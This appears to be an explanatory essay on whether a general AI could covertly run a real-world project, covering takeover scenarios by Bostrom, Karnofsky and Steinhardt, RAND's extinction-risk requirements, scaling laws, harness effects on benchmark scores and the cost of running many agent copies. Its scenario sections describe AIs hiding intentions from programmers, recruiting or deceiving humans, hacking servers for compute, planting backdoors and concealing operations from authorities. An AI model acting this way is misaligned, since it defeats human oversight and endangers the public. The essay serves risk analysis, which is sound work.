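# Scaling, autonomy and physical action: could a general AI run a covert real-world project?

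## What a covert real-world project would require of an AI

A covert project is a sustained effort with physical results whose purpose or controller stays hidden from the people who would stop it. Smuggling rings and secret weapons programmes are human examples. Some writers on catastrophic risk have asked whether an artificial intelligence could also run one by secretly gathering money, people and equipment and using them to change something in the physical world. They have in mind a general AI, which can do most kinds of human cognitive work, regardless of its ability to move objects.

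Whether an AI could run such a project affects estimates of how dangerous AI is. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Much of any such estimate is a guess about feasibility. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked through several disaster scenarios and found the hacking and bioweapon ones harder than he had expected, so he moderately lowered his probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. According to Axios, they would first have to get much better at planning autonomously over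 the long term, hiding their actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a large body of data. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, parameters and data while keeping the method largely the same. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which costs money each time.

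A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To put it to work, engineers run it in a harness, which is software that gives the model memory, tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A model that pursues a goal in this way is an agent. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a similar but looser definition of agents as AI tools with the power to act on their own.

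### Three scenarios

The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a takeover in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and ends up far beyond human ability. In the third phase, which Bostrom calls covert preparation, the AI develops a robust long-term plan and may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they do not shut it down. Finally, it becomes so capable that secrecy no longer matters, and it acts openly.

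Bostrom credits this AI with "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, social manipulation, hacking and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI like that could run a covert project almost by definition, so the scenario doesn't help much in judging whether a weaker one could.

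Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes a scenario that doesn't require superintelligence. Each AI can do what a skilled person could do remotely from a computer, and the AIs' advantage is their number (he estimates that the hardware used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies). They earn money through trading and research. They also recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters" where the AIs can run factories and do research without risk of being shut down. Humans own the property on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect the danger. Karnofsky also describes a small-scale version, for a world that keeps human-level AI scarce. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruits a few helpers, and to an outsider the operation might look like people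 renting computers for quantitative finance. He calls all of this "necessarily speculative", and he assumes from the outset that the AIs coordinate against humanity.

Steinhardt's system is GPT-2030, an imagined successor to the 2023 model GPT-4. In an earlier forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, he estimated that it would work about five times as fast as a human, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, and would probably be superhuman at coding and hacking. He then wrote four vignettes about a somewhat stronger version. In one, a user leaves the model collecting facts about physics for several weeks. The habit becomes a drive, and the model breaks into other people's machines to get more compute.

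Another vignette is closer to a covert project in the strict sense. An AI that makes business decisions for a company develops cheap household robots, puts a hidden backdoor in them and waits until people have bought hundreds of millions. The factory operates openly, and the only secret is the purpose of one part of the product. Steinhardt estimates a 3 to 20 percent chance that something like each vignette is possible, assuming a system this capable already exists.

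Both later scenarios require much less of the AI than Bostrom's does. They rely instead on large numbers of copies and on other people's property.

### The sceptical argument and the reply

Sceptics think that all of these stories skip the difficult parts. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Scaling makes a model better at predicting text. Better prediction is not agency, and it gives the model no goal to pursue.
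2. Training and running a general AI costs so much that only a few large organisations can pay for it, and they watch what they pay for.
3. Long plans fail, because small mistakes pile up over hundreds of steps.
4. Physical work needs hands, materials and experiments, and none of these gets much faster because somebody is thinking harder.
5. Secrecy fails as a project grows. Every new worker, supplier or payment is one more chance of discovery.

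On this view a larger training run buys a better text predictor, and a better text predictor is hardly any nearer to running a hidden laboratory. The reply takes the same points in order:

1. Tools supply the agency. Put a good enough predictor in a harness and it acts.
2. Others pay for the compute: the developer, a customer, or the owner of a hacked server.
3. Horizons lengthen. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, and that length has been growing.
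4. An AI without hands can hire people who have them.
5. Secrecy needs only inattention. A project can stay hidden because nobody has a reason to look.

On the first point, both sides could be right. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. This supports the sceptics, though the survey is more than a year old and the field moves quickly. The researchers were also answering a slightly different question, since someone can doubt that scaling leads to general intelligence and still accept that a scaled-up model with a browser and a bank account will act in the world.

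The fourth reply looks weaker than it sounds, because hired workers can do physical tasks but can't make a cell culture grow faster, and they may lack the practical skill the job needs. The disagreement about secrecy is mostly a factual one about how closely banks, landlords, suppliers and cloud companies check ordinary customers. Karnofsky's finance firm and Steinhardt's robots both depend on those checks not being very close.

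### The chain of requirements

Pulled apart, a covert project needs seven things. The right-hand column shows how Karnofsky's scenario provides each of them.

| Requirement | What it involves | In Karnofsky's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | A system that keeps choosing actions towards a goal | Assumed |
| A budget | Money for inference, wages, rent and materials | Trading, research, valuable inventions |
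| Sustained planning | Weeks or months of work, with recovery from mistakes | Assumed |
| People | Workers, suppliers, someone to sign the lease | Allies won by promises, deception or threats |
| Machines | Control of equipment that moves matter | Remotely operated robots, factories at the headquarters |
| Practical know-how | The skill and test results that make a design work | Assumed: copies as skilled as scientists and engineers |
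| Concealment | A purpose or controller that stays unknown | Property in human names, faked signs of normal work |

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that three of the seven requirements in the table are met, so it can't be evidence that they are easy to meet. The assumptions fit his aim, which was to show what human-level AIs could do if they existed and turned hostile.

Multiplying the probabilities for each row to estimate an AI's overall chance of success assumes that the requirements are independent. In an invented example where an AI has a 60 percent chance of meeting each of the seven requirements, multiplying gives 0.6⁷, or about 2.8 percent, which looks reassuringly low.

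The multiplication is only valid if the stages are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. An AI that is good enough to earn money unnoticed is probably also good at planning and at dealing with people. So suppose instead that we don't know which of two kinds of AI we face. There is a 50 percent chance that it is a strong one, which manages each stage with probability 0.95, and a 50 percent chance that it is a weak one, which manages each with probability 0.25. The average for any single stage is still 60 percent. The chance of getting through all seven is now

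0.5 × 0.95⁷ + 0.5 × 0.25⁷ ≈ 0.35,

or 35 percent, more than twelve times the first answer. Each success is evidence that the AI is the strong kind. After one completed stage the chance of completing the next rises from 60 to about 80 percent, and after two it is about 90.

Being able to substitute one method for another also raises the chance of success. If hiring people fails, the AI might use robots, and if it can't earn money, it might steal some. In the earlier example of independent stages, suppose each stage has two independent routes, each with a 60 percent chance of working. The chance of passing a stage is then 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, and the chance of passing all seven is about 30 percent.

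None of this proves that the true probability is high. A forecaster can just as easily overestimate it, for instance by treating concealment as a single hurdle when it has to last as long as the project does. With a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, a two-year project stays hidden only 29 percent of the time. Two routes may also share a weak point, such as a bank they both rely on. A long list of requirements doesn't by itself make a project improbable. Its chances depend on how hard the hardest requirement is for an AI that has already met the others, and on whether there is a way around it.

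### RAND's list of capabilities

RAND published the most systematic attempt at such a list in May 2025, in a report on extinction risk from AI. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to break it with nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. As Vermeer tells it in Scientific American, they found that an AI would need four things:

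- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

Without all four, the team concluded, the attempt would fail.

RAND's second item corresponds to machines in the table, and its third covers both people and concealment. RAND doesn't list money, sustained planning or practical know-how separately, presumably because an AI that controlled a chemical industry would already have them. The report's detailed scenarios still involve them. According to a passage quoted by the news site The Sociable, the pathogen scenario alone requires five separate abilities, from acquiring a pathogen to deploying it.

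RAND's fourth item has no counterpart in the chain, because a covert project can use a power grid that humans maintain unless it kills the people who maintain it. RAND's test was extreme. The team ruled out catastrophe or the collapse of society as too small, so a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would count as a failure, since more than 800,000 would survive. Vermeer's verdict that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" therefore applies only partly to something like a hidden workshop or an unregistered server farm. It applies best to the climate scenario, where the fifth sceptical premise also looks strong, because an AI would have to make a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring.

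Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues, in reply to RAND, that the slowness of a plan would not protect anyone from an AI that had already escaped human control, because the AI would be in no hurry. That seems right if nobody can stop the AI any more. But a covert project takes place while discovery would still end it, and each extra month adds to the risk of being discovered.

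### Could it, would it, and is compute the cause?

Arguments about these scenarios often conflate three questions: whether an AI could carry out a covert project, whether it would try, and, if it could, whether more compute would be the reason.

Karnofsky explicitly sets aside the question of whether an AI would choose to pursue such a project. Vermeer's team also asked only whether an attempt could succeed, although their list of requirements includes an objective to cause extinction. Steinhardt does address the question, describing how training and use might produce unwanted drives. Evidence about bank accounts, robots and laboratories has almost no bearing on it, because an AI that a criminal has told to run a secret project needs the same money and machines as one that started the project unprompted.

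The third question gets the least attention, and scenario writers concede more to the sceptics on it than one might expect. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, Steinhardt lists seven capabilities of his imagined system. He had argued in an earlier forecast that six of them, including superhuman hacking and persuasion, were plausible by 2030. He adds the seventh, human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling, as a further assumption, on the premise that AI will get there eventually.

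*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis went further and denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. If Davis is right, a much larger training run might produce a far cleverer system that still couldn't get a laboratory built. Conversely, an existing model could become able to run a project without new training if somebody gave it better tools and a budget.

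## What more compute adds and what it leaves out

The sceptics' first premise was that scaling only makes a model better at predicting text. This is close to right as a description of what researchers have measured. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of many training runs. It relates the size of a run to how well the finished model predicts text.

### What a scaling law predicts

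Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a model that was certain and right would have an error of 0.
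- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b, along with E, from the data.

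Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla was clearly better on a wide range of tests, so this well-known scaling result is partly about improving a model without extra compute.

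The 20-to-1 rule minimises only training loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants for this formula turned out to be off, because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and fitted the formula again to 240 runs. They were then working at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their version is

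L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

The table below shows the losses the formula gives for Chinchilla's parameter and token counts, and for ten times as many of each. The last column converts each loss L into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token (a geometric mean, e⁻ᴸ).

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Probability of correct token |
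|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.89 | 15.2% |
| No limit on either | – | – | – | 1.82 | 16.2% |

A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 4 percent. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the data had around 16 billion parameters, and the formula isn't settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another with lower error in most of its comparisons. But any power law of this sort has diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the well-known scaling charts hide them, because both axes are logarithmic, which makes a flattening curve look like a straight downward line.

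A small drop in average loss can still be worth having. Most tokens are easy to predict, and hard ones, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation, are rare, so a model that learned to get all the hard ones right would barely lower its average loss.

### Why loss is a poor guide to abilities and goals

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI scaling myths* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Users care whether a model can do a task, they argued, and no law predicts which new tasks a larger model will be able to do.

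Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a partial answer from the researcher Rylan Schaeffer, who thinks abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers use harsh tests. In a hypothetical ten-step task that counts as a success only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds on about 11 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds on about 60 percent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the test result. Schaeffer concluded that a general AI, if one arrives, should be foreseeable.

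That probably explains some of the surprises. It is much less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster would have to know in advance which steps a task contains and how success at each one depends on the loss. Nobody has that information for renting a warehouse under a false name. A covert project is also an especially hard test, because failing at even one stage in ten usually means the whole project fails.

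Loss is even less informative about a model's goals. Training text includes fraudsters' emails as well as police reports about them, and a good predictor can continue either. Its loss is averaged over text by authors who wanted different things. Two models with the same loss could behave very differently in use, depending on their later training and instructions.

### From predictor to agent

Developers start with pre-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The scaling formula describes this stage, where more compute means more parameters, more text or both. The resulting model can continue any document, but if someone types in a question, it may well continue with another question.

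Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a lot of compute, but the compute is useless without tasks and a reliable way of scoring them. Coding and mathematics suit the method because a program can often check the answer. At this stage, training begins to favour getting a result over imitating text, which is the closest the process comes to pursuing a goal. The resulting tendency to finish the task at hand needn't amount to a lasting aim of the model's own.

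The harness supplies the rest, namely memory, tools and the loop. Building a harness takes ordinary programming and no training compute, but running it uses inference compute at every turn.

| Step | What it changes | What it needs besides compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The parameters, towards predicting text | Text, and a method that makes good use of it |
| Reinforcement learning | The parameters, towards scoring well on tasks | Tasks and a way to score them |
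| Harness | What the model sees and can do | Software, tools, access, instructions |

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested how much each part of an agent system matters. Their agents had to find and operate published scientific models, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. Over 8,640 runs, the researchers varied the size of the language model, the time limit, the information in the instructions and two other settings. On all three tasks where the scientific model was the better choice, going from no extra information to a full recipe changed the score more than going from a 35-billion-parameter language model to a 397-billion-parameter one.

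The ranking was different for Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the time limit mattered most and information came second. Four tasks are also a small sample, and about 54 percent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same set-up. Still, whoever runs an agent can improve it without training anything. For a covert project, a human accomplice who knows the procedure might help more than a bigger model.

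### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for scaling is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton saw that, over decades, AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs. This helped for a while, but then search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those programs.

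According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Sutton warns against engineering that encodes knowledge of one particular domain. He recommends better general methods, though people sometimes quote him as if he had written that ideas don't matter. CeSIA's example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which contains no specific knowledge about language and improves as compute and data grow. Read this way, Sutton's lesson supports reinforcement learning just as much as it supports a larger pre-training run. Sutton also gives no date for when general methods will win.

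*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives one of the clearest statements of a more specific argument, about text prediction, before arguing against it. Any question that a person can answer in words can be turned into text for the model to continue. Good enough prediction would therefore include human-level question answering, which many researchers think is as hard as any other problem in AI. Prediction improves smoothly with scale, so on this argument developers need only keep scaling up. A commenter on the post suggested that, because text on the internet includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments, the simplest way for a model to predict that text may be to do the reasoning itself.

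Pre-training has also kept to its trend better than its reputation suggests. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 but disappointed many people. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated a trend from eight models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on that trend or slightly above it. This is one blogger's estimate, but it suggests that people were disappointed because they had expected too much from ten times the compute.

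### The case against scaling alone

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* answers the prediction argument with a hypothetical machine that stores all its training text in a table and returns the most common continuation of its input. With unlimited text and memory, this machine would also reach any level of prediction accuracy, but nobody thinks it would lead to general AI in the real world. A scaling argument therefore has to show that performance improves fast enough to reach general AI with the text and compute people can actually get. The post compares careless scaling arguments to arguing that a ladder can reach the moon because every extra metre has so far taken the climber a metre higher.

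The post also notes that even GPT-1 beat humans at predicting the next word, so human-level prediction evidently doesn't bring human-level thought. GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't find its way through a small maze described in words, which suggested that it had memorised a lot of chess. Developers who try to keep training a model on new material run into "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses what it had learned before. The post acknowledges that none of this strongly refutes the scaling view.

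The commenter replied that most of these objections would also show that humans aren't intelligent, since people forget things too. The author answered that a text predictor might rely on a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb, which together produce convincing text but fail in unfamiliar situations. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and researchers can at least partly test it by putting a model in an unfamiliar situation and observing how it performs.

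Narayanan and Kapoor raised more practical objections and saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general AI. Companies were already using all the readily available text. They estimated that the usable speech in YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video would come to much less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. They expected text written by models to fill particular gaps in the training data, but not to replace human text. Customers also wanted cheap models, which pushed developers towards smaller ones. Technology trends sometimes stop without any earlier sign in the data, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s.

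Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks that the missing piece is a world model, a component that predicts the state of the world after an action. A system with one can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun argued that such a model has to learn from images, video and other noisy data as well as text. He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Both LeCun and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in this debate, and his own company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

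Most respondents to the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence seem to agree more with LeCun than with the people he was attacking. But the survey asked about scaling up "current approaches", which one respondent could have taken to mean larger pre-training runs and another to include reinforcement learning and tools. The survey is therefore good evidence that the profession thought something was missing in early 2025, but it gives little indication of what.

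### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was a better model than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI judged that September that OpenAI had used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had focused on post-training, meaning everything done to the parameters after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Earlier GPT generations had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another step of that size would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

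Epoch AI counted only the final training run, so its finding doesn't show that better models can be built without more compute. Developers also use compute for experiments to decide what goes into that run, and Epoch AI concluded from media reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably larger than the total behind GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have needed the extra research compute to find out how to train GPT-5 with a smaller final run.

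Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited years of research and large-scale work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 separates compute from other factors more clearly. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with a human baseline.

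ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two sets of results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

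| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both harnesses ran the same trained model, so training compute can't explain the gap between the scores. Higher spending on inference can't explain it either, because the better runs cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

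OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

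The result still depends on the model, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only keeps the model's own work from being discarded. With the same two settings, the weaker Sol scored only 38.3 percent, though the comparison is rough because Sol and Astra played different sets of games. On the ordinary harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.4 percent (GPT-5.5) to 7.8 percent (Sol) and then to 62.7 percent (Astra). Those gains came from better models, but how much was due to compute and how much to method is unknown. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

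A near-perfect score also doesn't make Astra a general AI, and ARC Prize explicitly doesn't claim that it is one. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and they include no real-world obstacles such as a landlord asking for references. The finding about memory does carry over to a covert project, because an agent that works for weeks needs a record of what it has tried and why. In this case, a change of software was enough to supply that record.

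### Predictions that have failed

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that language models tended to do poorly on benchmarks of learning unfamiliar tasks, and they counted this as evidence for the sceptical view. That evidence no longer holds, because Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from machines.

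The maze example also looks dated. When ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, where it could write and execute code, Astra built its own solver for a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models and used them to plan. This counts against the view that language models can't do such a thing at all. LeCun can fairly answer that a small grid with fixed rules is very different from the noisy data he has in mind.

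In Fortune (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He was wrong if he meant that models would soon stop improving. His more careful claim, that the measures which improve with scale don't capture comprehension, still holds for loss.

Enthusiasts for scaling have also had failures. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the dominant story was that ever larger models would lead to general AI and then superintelligence. Within two years, the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. In *The Most Expensive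 Assumption in AI*, Dubach quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field must return to "the age of research". Dubach also points out that the leading companies now build Python interpreters into their systems, which run on ordinary processors and don't depend on a larger training run.

People who expected progress to stall underestimated how capable the models would become. The gains also didn't come mainly from ever larger pre-training runs, as others had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor did rather well on this point, since they had predicted pressure towards smaller models.

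### What "alone" can mean

Whether scaling alone could produce an AI able to run a covert project depends on what the word "alone" rules out.

If scaling means only a larger pre-training run, the sceptics are right, almost by definition, that it would not enable an AI to run a covert real-world project, because a text predictor with nothing added returns text and stops. However, hardly anyone would try to use such a system as an agent.

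If "alone" instead rules out only new ideas, and developers may use the whole 2026 recipe, with reinforcement learning and a good harness, nobody knows whether more compute would be enough. LeCun and most of the surveyed researchers think something is missing. Astra's results count somewhat against that view, but developers have kept changing their methods while adding compute, so no experiment has isolated the effect of compute.

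Scaling could also be defined to include the compute that companies use to search for new methods. Almost every advance would then count as partly due to scaling, but only because the definition included research.

The true version of the claim offers little reassurance to anyone worried about covert projects. It shows that a bare predictor lacks scored tasks, software, tools and permission to use them, but developers and their customers already add all of these when they build ordinary agents.

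## The cost of training and running a general AI

The sceptics' second premise was that only a few watchful organisations can afford a general AI. If that is right, a covert project would be detected before it started, because a system that needs a data centre also needs chips, cooling, a grid connection and people to approve the spending.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post, gives an early version of this argument. Bostrom had suggested that a promising AI might very quickly become much more capable by moving onto more hardware. The post replies that there would be no spare hardware, because developers with a promising system would already be running it on nearly the best machines they could get. An AI with plans in the physical world would also need a lot of computing, energy and maintenance, all of which take years to build up.

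The cost argument combines three costs: training the model, keeping one copy of it in memory, and running it for each task. These costs differ greatly, and only training needs a large data centre.

### How to estimate each cost

Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, as in the previous section. For every token of text, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. A developer does this computation once per model.

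Running a trained model requires only prediction, so it takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and in many recent models, called mixtures of experts, they are only a fraction of the total. The amount of calculation in both training and use depends on the number of active parameters, but the hardware still has to hold all the parameters.

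| Cost | Rough formula | When someone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × active parameters × training tokens, in FLOP | Once per model |
| Holding a copy | All parameters × bytes per parameter, in memory | As long as the copy runs, however many agents share it |
| Running | 2 × active parameters, in FLOP | For every token |

### An example: Mistral Large 4

In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the parameters of its largest model, Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model like this one. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

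*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, the chips that do the calculation. That is around 5.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $23 million at an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, not counting staff or failed experiments.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

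Holding a copy of Mistral Large 4 takes much less hardware. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the model takes up about 1,000 GB of memory. A server with eight 141 GB GPUs has 1,128 GB, so the model just fits.

The remaining 128 GB has to hold the agents' working memory, because a model stores some data about every token it processes. Epoch AI estimates that this data takes up about 280 MB per 8,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If Mistral's model is similar, the server has room for about 28 agents with 128,000 tokens of history each. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would halve the space they take and leave room for many more agents.

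Finally, suppose an agent reads 50 million tokens a day and writes 2 million. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written:

50 × $0.70 + 2 × $2.10 = $39.20 a day.

At the preview prices earlier in October ($1.36 and $4.18), the same work would have cost about $76. Mistral also charges only $0.07 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and doesn't need to process again. If 80 percent of the agent's input is cached, the bill falls to $14 a day, or about $5,100 a year.

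These prices are harder to get for someone who wants to keep the agent off other people's computers. To generate a token, the chips first have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes about as long for several hundred users as for one. Large providers therefore serve many users together and split the cost. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GPUs, each extra user raises the total output until there are about 870. At the same assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, a private server with eight GPUs costs $768 a day, which is still an ordinary business expense, but it would have to run about twenty agents to match Mistral's uncached price.

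### How many copies the training hardware can run

Karnofsky argued that whoever trains the first general AI will then have enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. This follows because training on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and producing a token takes 2 × N. The compute for one training run is therefore enough to process 3 × D tokens, and D is now often more than ten trillion.

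To get a number of agents, take a training run the size of Grok 4's and use the same compute to run a model with 49 billion active parameters:

- tokens: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵
- one agent working for a year at 100 tokens a second: about 3.2 × 10⁹ tokens
- agent-years: 5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 million

If the training run lasted three months, the hardware used for it could run about 6.5 million such agents at once. *Counting AGIs* quotes similar claims, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it.

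The calculation leaves out several factors that would reduce the number of agents. A model trained with that much compute would probably have more than 49 billion active parameters, and ten times as many would mean a tenth as many agents. Agents also read far more than they write, and the chips have to process what they read. The model compares each new token with everything already in the agent's history, which takes more calculation as the history grows. And when a model is writing, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

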